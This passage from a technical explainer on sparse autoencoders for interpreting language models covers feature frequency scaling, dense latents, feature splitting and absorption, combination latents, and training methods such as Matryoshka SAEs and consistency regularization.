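$$\text{error}(N) = \sum_{i>N} C\,i^{-(1+a)} \approx C\int_N^\infty i^{-(1+a)}\,di = \frac{C}{a}\,N^{-a}.$$

Each doubling of the dictionary multiplies the error by $2^{-a}$, a cut of 29% if $a$ is 0.5 and about 10% if $a$ is 0.16. (Features that vary continuously can use many latents each, which changes the result.)

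In the previous section's measurements, the part of the GPT-4 error that depends on dictionary size falls as about $n^{-0.16}$ at $k = 32$. The error in the eight GPT-2 dictionaries falls as about $n^{-0.15}$ from 3,072 latents on, though 0.15 is too low if some of that error would remain however large the dictionary. If the model is right, these exponents imply that feature frequencies fall slightly faster than $1/i$.

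The Claude experiment gives a second estimate of $a$. In the model, the threshold is the frequency of the $N$th feature, which is proportional to $N^{-(1+a)}$. The number of alive latents rises about 11-fold between the smallest and largest Claude dictionaries, so the threshold should fall 11-fold if $a$ is near zero, 17-fold if $a$ is 0.16, and 39-fold if $a$ is 0.5. Since the curves nearly coincided after rescaling by the number of alive latents, 0.5 looks too high. A value of 0.16 would be hard to tell from zero on a logarithmic plot. I would not put much weight on the exact number, but the two estimates are compatible.

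The allocation model is less accurate on artificial data, where researchers know the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions. The most common feature appeared in about 1 in 16 samples and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000, and each sample contained 20 features on average. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. The allocation model predicts that an SAE with one latent per feature will find all the features, but the TopK SAE found 43% of them and the other three designs found 7 to 9%.

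Almost all the features the SAEs did find were among the most frequent, as the model predicts. The SAEs still explained 71% of the variance. The most frequent 9% of the features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, while the rarest 57% account for only about 1.4%, so an SAE can miss most of the features and lose very little explained variance. But rarity can't fully explain why SAEs miss features. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

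This test is harsh because it has 32 features for each dimension and 20 present at once, so the orthogonality assumption fails badly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It recommends testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, arguing that dictionaries for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. Nobody has counted a language model's features, so "always" is an inference from evidence such as the missing boroughs. SAEs did better on this benchmark. Each latent was scored on how well it detected its best-matching feature, with a measure that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best design reached about 0.88, while classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

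Frequency does seem to determine which features an SAE learns first. It is much less certain how many features an SAE learns with a given number of latents, and the simple model probably overestimates that number.

### Why L0 hardly grows

A new latent raises average L0 only by its own firing frequency. Suppose that frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$th most common item is about $1/i$ times as frequent as the most common one. This is roughly true of words. To keep any frequency from exceeding 1, let

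$$p_i = \min(1,\; c/i), \qquad c = 7.8.$$

The seven most frequent latents then fire on every token. A dictionary with a million latents has

$$\mathrm{L0} = 7 + 7.8\sum_{i=8}^{1{,}000{,}000}\frac{1}{i} \approx 99.$$

The thousand most frequent latents, a tenth of a percent of the dictionary, contribute about 45 of this. The last half million contribute 5.4.

Making the dictionary 32 times as large raises L0 by $7.8 \times \ln 32 \approx 27$, to about 126, because the sum of $1/i$ grows logarithmically. The 31 million new latents add only 27 because each fires, on average, about once in 1.1 million tokens.

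The result depends heavily on how fast the frequencies fall. In each row below, a million latents give an L0 of about 100, and the last column shows how much L0 rises if the same pattern continues to 32 million latents.

| Frequency falls as | The millionth latent fires once in | L0 added by 31 million more latents |
|---|---|---|
| $i^{-0.74}$ | 38,000 tokens | 150 |
| $i^{-1}$ | 130,000 tokens | 27 |
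| $i^{-1.16}$ | 360,000 tokens | 7 |
| $i^{-1.5}$ | 5 million tokens | 0.3 |

L0 rises by only 7 if the exponent is 1.16, as the GPT-4 errors suggest. The increase is negligible if the tail is steeper, and L0 more than doubles if it is shallower.

Old latents generally don't keep firing as before when a dictionary grows, though all of these figures assume they do. Among the GPT-2 dictionaries, a 32-fold increase in size raised L0 by only 1.5. L0 would have risen by about 20 if those latents had followed Zipf's law and the old ones had kept firing. The difference fits Leask and colleagues' finding, from moving latents between dictionaries, that some new latents are narrower versions of old ones and replace them. For instance, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest Claude dictionary corresponds to eleven in the largest. Other new latents cover new subjects, such as a group about earthquakes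 that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

In a TopK SAE this replacement is unavoidable, because whenever a new latent fires, some other latent has to drop out.

### How often latents actually fire

The measured frequencies are only roughly Zipf-like. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and a $k$ of 16 on text-retrieval models, which turn queries and documents into vectors for a search engine to compare. They counted how often latents fired across MS MARCO, a large collection of text passages. The most frequent latents fired almost everywhere, and below them, frequency fell more slowly than word frequency does.

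The fit was good enough for Clavié and colleagues to treat the latents as words and apply BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rarer terms. This worked without further training on search tasks, and it gave better results than the model's normal method for two of the three retrieval models.

A language model also sorted the latents by type. Most were about broad topics, such as software development, and about a third responded to particular words. Only about 10% tracked a single narrow idea, such as buying. This is roughly what we would expect from a small dictionary if SAEs learn frequent features first. However, these SAEs were trained on a model that doesn't generate text, and the proportions may differ for one that does.

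For a generative model, Michaud and colleagues measured how quickly frequency falls with rank $i$ between the 100th and the 10,000th most frequent latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs. It fell as $i^{-0.74}$ in one with 16K latents and as $i^{-0.57}$ in one with 32K. In their model, frequency falls as $i^{-(1+a)}$, so the measurements don't support their conclusion that the data suggests an $a$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, which would require exponents of 1.5 to 1.7. The measured curves are shallower than Zipf's law, and if they continued, L0 would grow quickly, as in the first row of the table above.

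They probably don't continue, because the bell-shaped distribution of log frequencies that Gao and colleagues found gets steeper towards the rare end. Latent frequencies are also an unreliable guide to feature frequencies. If several narrow latents share one frequent feature, each fires less often than the feature occurs, which flattens the curve. Michaud and colleagues mention several distortions of this kind, so their measurements don't rule out features that follow Zipf's law or something steeper.

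Image models seem to have steeper tails. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) applies the same search formula to SAE latents for images and reports exponents between 1.20 and 2.32 on seven datasets. These exponents are based on the share of images in which a latent fires at all, so they aren't directly comparable with those based on frequencies per token of general text. Several of the datasets also cover a single subject, such as birds or cars, so most latents may have had little to respond to.

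### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

At the other end of the distribution, some latents fire very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Ten such latents add at least 1 to average L0, regardless of dictionary size.

In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, they found 21 dense latents that raise or lower the probability of next tokens starting with a particular letter. One of these, for the letter R, fires on 16% of tokens. These 21 are 20% of the layer's dense latents, so about 105 of its 16,384 latents are dense. Together, those 105 add at least 10 to average L0, though they make up well under 1% of the dictionary. Dense latents are more common in the last two layers than in the middle of the model, where their share is fairly steady.

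Dense latents seem to reflect something in the model's activations rather than a side effect of training. Sun and colleagues took the directions of the dense latents in one SAE, removed everything along those directions from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned about as many dense latents as before. The result was the same with 16K and 32K latents.

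Many of the latents that fire most often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If one or the other fires on nearly every token, the pair adds almost 1 to L0 while describing a single quantity.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. Some track position in a sentence, paragraph or text, which is useful to a language model on every token. Others affect how uncertain the model is about the next token, and others distinguish nouns, verbs and other content words from function words.

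One group of dense latents could matter for rare concepts. These are pairs in the middle layers that seem to track the current topic, whatever it is. In one text, a pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer, and in another between healthcare and a press conference. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along one of these latents' directions as it wrote, the text often moved towards the topic that the latent had tracked earlier in the same passage. A language model judged which of the two latents each continuation matched. For the 11 best pairs, it was unable to tell in 2 to 5% of cases when it was given examples from the same passage, but in 53 to 80% when the examples came from other passages.

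If this interpretation is right, a language model can track a rare topic using a direction that it reuses for other topics elsewhere. The SAE could then carry some information about the topic in a latent that isn't dedicated to it, and that latent's usual label wouldn't reveal the information. But Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents track some general property that is hard to describe.

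The usual training methods do little to prevent dense latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, point out that a penalty on L0 depends only on the sum of the firing frequencies. A thousand latents that each fire on 5% of tokens and a hundred that each fire on 50% both give an L0 of 50, so both incur the same penalty. TopK has the same blind spot. They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

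$$\lambda\sum_i\left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right).$$

With $p_0 = 0.1$, the extra term is 25 for the thousand latents and 250 for the hundred. It barely affects rare latents, because the square of a small frequency is negligible. In SAEs with 131K latents for Gemma 2 9B, adding this term removed nearly all the dense latents and raised reconstruction error only slightly at a given L0.

It is less clear whether SAEs should be trained to avoid dense latents. Smith and colleagues found that latents tend to be harder to interpret the more often they fire, which is a reason to penalize frequent firing. Sun and colleagues object that such penalties suppress latents that represent something real. Their retraining experiment supports the existence of dense signals, though they acknowledge that the dense latents may represent mixtures of those signals. Penalizing the SAE also doesn't change the language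 model, so an SAE without dense latents must either leave the dense signals in its reconstruction error or spread them over more latents that fire less often. Smith and colleagues suspect that the penalty may be splitting one uninterpretable dense latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret.

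## Feature splitting, absorption and latents for combinations

A larger dictionary has latents for concepts that a smaller one missed, but it also represents the concepts they share differently. In feature splitting, several narrower latents may replace one broad latent. In feature absorption, a broad latent may remain but stop firing on cases that have their own narrower latent. Latents for separate properties, such as "blue" and "square", may also merge into latents for combinations, such as "blue square". Each change lets an SAE represent a token with fewer active latents at the same reconstruction error, so training can produce it even if the language model keeps the original features separate.

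### Splitting

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known example, from SAEs of several sizes trained on a one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. It seemed to fire on every token of such strings. In the SAE with 4,096 latents, three latents together covered the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters in base64, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text (ASCII). The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more latents for base64.

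The split first looked like a bug, because Bricken and colleagues had studied one of the three latents in detail and it didn't fire on all base64 strings. The ASCII latent was the hardest to explain, and the clue was that it fired strongly on "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The letter and digit latents raise the probability of mostly the same next tokens, but the digit latent raises the probability of digits much less. This is probably because the model's tokenizer merges adjacent digits into one token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another.

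When Bricken and colleagues traced latents for technical writing from one dictionary size to the next, some split and others merged, so splits don't always form a tree. The smallest SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The largest of the three SAEs had one for "the" in text about machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely.

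Feature splitting also happens in much larger models. The smallest Claude dictionary has one San Francisco latent, the middle dictionary, with 4 million latents, has two, and the largest has eleven. Templeton and colleagues found that the latents produced by splitting point in similar directions to the original and represent more specific concepts.

A small calculation shows why training favours splitting. Suppose that base64 tokens come in three equally common kinds, and that each token's activation is the sum of a shared "base64" direction and a direction for its kind. All four directions have length 1 and are orthogonal. An SAE could represent these tokens in three ways:

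| Latents in the dictionary | Number of latents | Active on each base64 token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for base64 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One for base64 and one for each kind | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| One for each kind | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If the SAE has only one latent for the three kinds of base64 text, it does best by pointing that latent at their average. With more latents, it can remove the resulting error by splitting the general latent into one for each kind. Keeping the general latent as well would double the number of active latents and take up an extra place in the dictionary. After splitting, the "base64" direction remains a component of all three decoder directions, but no latent represents it alone.

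### Absorption

In absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't fire on some of the tokens that fit it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening as the dictionary grows, in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents.

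Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to features that form a hierarchy, in which a child feature is present only when its parent is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "the word *short*". A faithful code has one latent for each feature. In the absorbed code, the child latent's decoder direction is the sum of both features' directions, and the parent latent stays off whenever the child is present.

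| Features present | Active latents, faithful code | Active latents, absorbed code | Squared error, either code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the parent is present on 25% of tokens and the child on 5%, these latents add 0.30 to average L0 under the faithful code and 0.25 under the absorbed one. Absorption always reduces average L0 by the child's frequency. It requires a narrow latent for the child but no extra latents beyond those in the faithful code, and larger dictionaries have more narrow latents.

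Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four features at these frequencies and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one rare feature occurred only alongside the common one, the SAE learned the absorbed code for that pair and still recovered the other two. The SAE had as many latents as features, so having too many or too few latents didn't cause the absorption. Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE with no L1 penalty, on a slightly larger set of features.

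Absorption can also be partial. Let $\delta$ be the share of the parent's direction that the narrow latent supplies, from 0 in the faithful code to 1 in the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues prove that the reconstruction is perfect at every $\delta$, while the L1 penalty on tokens with both features is proportional to $2-\delta$. Their proof doesn't charge for the narrow latent's longer decoder direction. With the length factor from the Claude loss, the penalty is proportional to

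$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which still falls all the way, from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on the number of active latents works differently, because that number drops only at $\delta = 1$, when the broad latent switches off completely.

With absorption, if the child occurs without the parent, the narrow latent adds some of the parent's direction where it doesn't belong. The broad latent can't subtract it because activations can't be negative. Absorption can still occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. In one of the artificial tests, the child occurred alone 5% of the time, and the broad latent still fired at only 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. In another, the parent's strength varied slightly from token to token. The broad latent fired at 0.22 when both features were at full strength, and it didn't fire at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75.

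Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a more general result for an idealized SAE with an L1 penalty, whose encoder always finds the best activations. If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, an optimal dictionary cannot contain both unless their directions are identical. Splitting avoids this by replacing "dog" with a separate latent for each breed, while absorption restricts "dog" to dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. In both cases, the resulting latents never fire together.

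This is a reason not to conclude from a split that the language model lacks the general feature. Dorrell also checked the condition on a real SAE for GPT-2 small, using about 14 million pairs from 3,700 of its more active latents. No pair violated the condition on text like the SAE's training data, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words is rarely active in English but fires widely in French, including every time a latent for words like "as" fires. So the lack of parent-child pairs depends on the SAE's training text as well as on the model.

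### The first-letter experiments

To measure absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues needed a feature whose correct value they knew for every token, so they chose the first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activation at that last word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property from an activation. They used 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing.

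They then looked for the same information in the public SAEs for this model with 16K and 65K latents. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Many of these latents looked like clean letter detectors, but no SAE identified the letters as well as the probes did. The latents gave few false alarms but missed many words when L0 was low, and a higher L0 reduced the misses but increased the false alarms.

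One SAE on layer 3, with 16K latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent for words starting with S. The latent's F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, is 0.81 out of 1. The latent fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word and the probe classifies it correctly. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fires instead.

The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the broad latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the broad latent does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. To test whether the model uses that contribution, Chanin and colleagues switched off each latent in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Switching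 off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. That effect mostly disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the latent beforehand, so the model was getting the letter S from a latent that anyone reading its top examples would label "short".

Chanin and colleagues turned this into a measurement of the absorption rate:

1. Find the latent or latents that together act as the detector for a letter.
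2. Collect the words on which all of them are silent but the probe is correct.
3. For each such word, find the latent whose removal does the most damage to the model's answer.
4. Count the word as absorbed if that latent's direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

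The first step also measures splitting by training a classifier on the single best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. Each additional latent that raises F1 by more than 0.03 counts as part of the split. In one SAE on layer 0, a second latent for L raised F1 by about 0.08, because one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on words starting with a capital "L". A second latent for N barely changed F1.

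Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including their own SAEs for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more frequent in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. For BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.49 at an L0 of 40. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.19 at an L0 of 100 for the same layer, dictionary size and training text. So a low L0 is supposed to make an SAE easier to interpret, but it also seems to make its general latents less reliable.

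These rates are probably underestimates. The test misses cases in which the broad latent still fires weakly, or in which several narrow latents share the parent's direction. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by about layer 18 the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and removing latents from the original word no longer has much effect. Jin and colleagues got rates of 0.147 for Llama-3-8B and 0.007 for Qwen3-8B, both on layer 20 with the same kind of SAE and the same L0. But the test covers only one family of 26 features, so I wouldn't assume that absorption is equally rare for other features in the Qwen model.

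### Latents for combinations

Splitting and absorption involve features in a hierarchy, but independent features can also merge into one latent. Suppose a language model represents each colour and each shape as a separate direction. An SAE can give each of them its own latent, so that two latents fire on a blue square, or it can have a latent for every combination, so that only one fires. Both codes can reconstruct the activation perfectly. Bussmann and colleagues call this merging feature composition and give the example of a "red triangle" latent.

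In general, $m$ attributes with $v$ possible values each need

- $mv$ latents at an L0 of $m$, if each value has its own latent, or
- $v^m$ latents at an L0 of 1, if each combination does.

Three colours and three shapes take 6 latents if each value has its own latent, or 9 if each combination does. The three extra latents halve the L0, from 2 to 1. Three attributes with ten values each take 30 latents at an L0 of 3, or 1,000 at an L0 of 1. An intermediate code that merges two of the three attributes and leaves the other separate takes 110 latents at an L0 of 2.

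An L1 penalty also favours combinations, though less strongly. If the $m$ directions are orthogonal and each have strength 1, separate latents have a total activation of $m$, while one latent pointing along their sum has an activation of $\sqrt{m}$. For three attributes, using the combined latent reduces the penalty from 3 to 1.73.

Combinations use up latents, so a small dictionary can't afford many of them. The allocation model from Michaud and colleagues gives a rough idea of when they become worthwhile. In that model, a latent for a new feature with frequency $p_{\text{new}}$ lowers the loss by $(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{new}}$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active latent. A latent for a pair of features that already have their own latents, and that occur together with frequency $p_{\text{pair}}$, lowers it by $\lambda\,p_{\text{pair}}$, because one latent then fires in place of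 two. The combination is the better use of a latent if

$$\frac{p_{\text{pair}}}{p_{\text{new}}} > \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the pair has to be more than nine times as common as the new feature. This condition is hard to meet in a small dictionary, which still lacks latents for many common features. In a large dictionary, the features without latents are all rare, so many pairs of common features meet it. The model therefore predicts that as a dictionary grows, more of its new latents will represent combinations. The model is simplified, but this prediction doesn't depend on the exact value of $\lambda$.

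It is harder to measure combinations than absorption, because nobody has a list of the language model's separate features. Bussmann and colleagues use an indirect measure. For each latent, they find the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any other latent's, and then take the average. "Blue square" and "blue circle" share a component, so their cosine is 0.5 if the underlying features are orthogonal. However, two latents split from the same parent can have that cosine too, and an absorbed pair can reach 0.71. A high average therefore indicates that latents overlap, without showing why. Leask and colleagues found more direct evidence by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. (Feature hedging also mixes features within a latent, but it happens when an SAE has too few latents or too low an L0.)

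A latent for a combination can be correct, because the language model may use some combinations as features in their own right, with effects that their parts don't have. Training an SAE only to reconstruct activations doesn't distinguish these combinations from ones that merely occur often.

### Reading a latent as a detector

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly. These examples can show that the latent fires on text that doesn't fit the label, but they don't show where it fails to fire on text that does. Feature splitting, absorption and latents for combinations mostly cause such failures to fire.

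After a split, a latent labelled "base64" may respond only to base64 digits. Someone who used it to find base64 would miss most of the letters. This is fairly easy to fix by searching for the related latents, which point in similar directions. Chanin and colleagues don't think such splits are necessarily a problem, since separate latents for lowercase and capital letters can be useful.

The gaps left by absorption are harder to find because a reader can't predict them from the latent's label, and the latents that fill them have labels, such as "short", that don't indicate the missing feature. Finding every word that starts with S might require the broad latent and many latents for single words. Chanin and colleagues worry most about uses that require confidence that a latent tracks a behaviour completely, such as detecting bias or deception. If the "deception" latent is inactive, the text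 may still contain a kind of deception that has its own latent.

When latents represent combinations, there may be no general latent for an attribute value such as "blue". In the example with three attributes of ten values each, "blue" would be part of 100 of the 1,000 latents. Switching off "blue square" would remove the colour from squares but leave other blue shapes unaffected.

Automated interpretability scores don't reliably detect these problems. Jin and colleagues used a test in which one language model describes a latent from examples, and a second uses the description to predict whether the latent fires on new text. The four SAE designs they tested on Gemma-2-2B all scored 0.93, although their absorption rates varied between 0.04 and 0.19. A latent that fails to fire in a few places where it should is still easy to describe, and it still fires roughly where the description predicts.

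### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to keep general latents intact in a large dictionary. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires the first few thousand to reconstruct the activation as well as they can without the rest. The loss adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

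where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes in $\mathcal{M}$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose that the parent's latent from the earlier example is among the first 2,048 and the child's comes later. On a token with both features, the smallest dictionary can't represent the child, so its error is 1. If the parent's latent also switches off, the error rises to 2. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now increases the error of every nested dictionary that includes the parent's latent but not the child's. The small dictionaries also don't have room for every narrow latent, which favours broad ones and discourages splitting.

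At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It used one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK used three. But it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0s, it damaged the language model's predictions about as much as BatchTopK did. Bussmann and colleagues also compared dictionaries with 4K, 16K and 65K latents. On almost all of their measures, the Matryoshka SAEs stayed level or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse.

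The nested loss should protect a parent from absorption only if its latent is in an earlier group than the child's. More than half of the 65,536 latents are in the last group, and nothing in the loss discourages absorption between two of them. First letters are common features, so their latents probably come early, and the first-letter test may make Matryoshka SAEs look better than a test on rare parents would. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in another training run or at another L0.

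### Consistency across tokens

Jin and colleagues take a different approach, which they call cross-sample consistency regularization. They argue that absorption arises because sparsity penalties treat each token separately. Their method adds a penalty that considers a latent's activations over a whole batch. For each latent $i$, let $j$ be the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and let $\rho_i$ be the cosine between them (or zero if it is negative). The penalty is

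$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j\rVert_2\big),$$

where $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations on every token in the batch.

To see how this differs from the usual penalties, take a batch of 1,000 tokens in which the parent is present on 250 and the child on 50 of those, all at strength 1:

| | Faithful code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Total active latents | 300 | 250 |
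| Total activation (L1) | 300 | 271 |
| $\lVert Z_i\rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j\rVert_2$ | 22.9 | 24.1 |

The first two rows favour absorption, and the third favours the faithful code. The weight $\rho_i^2$ strengthens the effect. It is zero for the faithful pair, whose directions are orthogonal, and 0.5 for the absorbed pair.

The incentive doesn't always work against absorption. In this example, without the weight, the sum of the two norms falls slightly at first and rises only once the narrow latent supplies a third of the parent's direction. Jin and colleagues give a general condition under which further absorption increases the sum, and 88% of the absorbed pairs in their SAEs met it.

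They compared their method, added to BatchTopK, with three other designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All the SAEs had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, and the figures are averages over five training runs. The KL score measures how little the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. It is 1 if they don't change and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than deleting the activation.

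| Design | Absorption rate | Latents per letter | Average highest cosine | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.9597 |
| Penalty on similar decoder directions | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.9615 |
| Consistency regularization | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.9628 |

Consistency regularization cut absorption by about two-thirds without reducing reconstruction quality. Matryoshka training cut it by about four-fifths but degraded the model's predictions about 6% more than BatchTopK did. Splitting hardly differed between the designs at this L0.

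On larger models, consistency regularization slightly lowered the KL score, from 0.9860 to 0.9858 on Llama-3-8B and from 0.9889 to 0.9874 on Qwen3-8B. The drop on Qwen3-8B increased the score's shortfall from 1 by about 14%, nearly as much as Matryoshka training did on that model. These results come from single training runs.

Less absorption also seems to make latents more useful for editing a model. In one test, researchers train a classifier on data with a misleading association, such as between profession and gender, then remove the latents for the misleading property. The score measures how much this improves the classifier. BatchTopK scored 0.035, consistency regularization 0.105 and Matryoshka 0.117.

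A stronger penalty reduces absorption further but makes reconstruction worse. When Jin and colleagues doubled the penalty's weight, the absorption rate fell from 0.059 to 0.043 and the KL score from 0.963 to 0.952. Removing the factor $\rho_i^2$, so that the penalty no longer depended on similarity, lowered the KL score to 0.844. Even with that factor, the method assumes that latents with similar directions are redundant. If the language model stores two distinct features in similar directions, the penalty may suppress a real distinction.

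## Whether splitting stops as the dictionary grows

If splitting never stopped, a large enough dictionary would have a separate latent for every activation. It could then reconstruct every token with a single active latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. Theory suggests that training pushes SAEs in this direction, though splitting stops early for some kinds of data. The few measurements on real models are mixed.

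### One latent for every activation

Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an L0 of 1 and unlimited latents could fill the space so densely that some latent points almost exactly at any given activation. Reconstruction would be perfect, but the dictionary would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Better reconstruction at the same L0 is therefore not always an improvement.

Such a dictionary wouldn't need training. Gao and colleagues start their TopK SAEs with each latent's encoder row matching its decoder column, and at infinite size this starting point is already optimal. A finite dictionary can also do well without training. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which 1,000 randomly constructed latents have a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best possible pair of latents.

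In practice, a dictionary can't cover every direction in activation space. GPT-2 small has 768-dimensional activations, and putting a latent within 30 degrees of every direction would take more than $10^{230}$ latents. But an SAE only has to reconstruct the activations that occur, so one latent per training token would be enough. The largest GPT-4 dictionary has 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,400 tokens per latent. That is still far from one latent per token, but reaching that limit is at least conceivable.

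### Rays from a central point

Dorrell also works out what the best possible dictionary looks like when latents are plentiful, again for an idealized SAE that always finds the best activations $z_t$ for each token. For $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lVert x_t - W_{\mathrm{dec}}z_t - b_{\mathrm{pre}}\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda\lVert z_t\rVert_1\Big],$$

where every decoder column has length 1.

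Dorrell shows that with a very wide dictionary, training on a loss like this can't get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, unless it is also the best solution overall. For any given latent activations, a formula gives the best decoder and offset, so the loss depends only on the activations. For $T$ tokens, it can be written as a convex (bowl-shaped) function of a $T \times T$ table containing the dot product of the activations for each pair of tokens. The number of latents limits which tables are possible, but any table that non-negative activations can produce needs at most $T(T+1)/2$ latents, so with that many, every local optimum is global. This takes 500,500 latents for just 1,000 tokens, so the result is useful for proofs but not for training.

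The optimum needs far fewer latents. As with latents for combinations, a single latent pointing along the sum of two others can replace them, giving the same reconstruction at a lower L1 penalty. So at the optimum, no token should activate more than one latent as long as spare latents are available.

Tokens can still share a latent if their activations lie in the same direction from the offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, on what Dorrell calls a ray. The latent fires at a different strength for each token. An activation at distance $r$ from the offset adds $(r-z)^2 + 2\lambda z$ to the loss if its latent fires at strength $z$. This is smallest at $z = r - \lambda$, or at zero if $r$ is below $\lambda$, so activations within $\lambda$ of the offset need no latent. The smallest optimal dictionary has one latent for each ray needed to reach all the others.

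The number of rays depends on where the offset is. When $\lambda$ is small, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. In one dimension this is the ordinary median, which has only two directions leading away from it, so two latents are always enough. If more than half the values equal the minimum, the median is the minimum and one latent is enough. This is consistent with the opposite-pointing pairs of dense latents that Sun and colleagues found.

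Dorrell's clearest example of splitting ending early uses points arranged in a cross on a plane. The geometric median is at the center of the cross, and each of the four arms lies along one ray from it. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on these points, only four ever fired. If 1,000 points were instead scattered at random over a disc, almost no two would share a ray, and the optimal dictionary would need nearly 1,000 latents.

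Language model activations are probably much more like the disc. In the cross, each point has only one feature. If a horizontal and a vertical feature could occur together at varying strengths, each ratio between them would produce a different ray. An activation that combines dozens of features will almost never lie on the same ray as another.

### When the idealized SAE would stop

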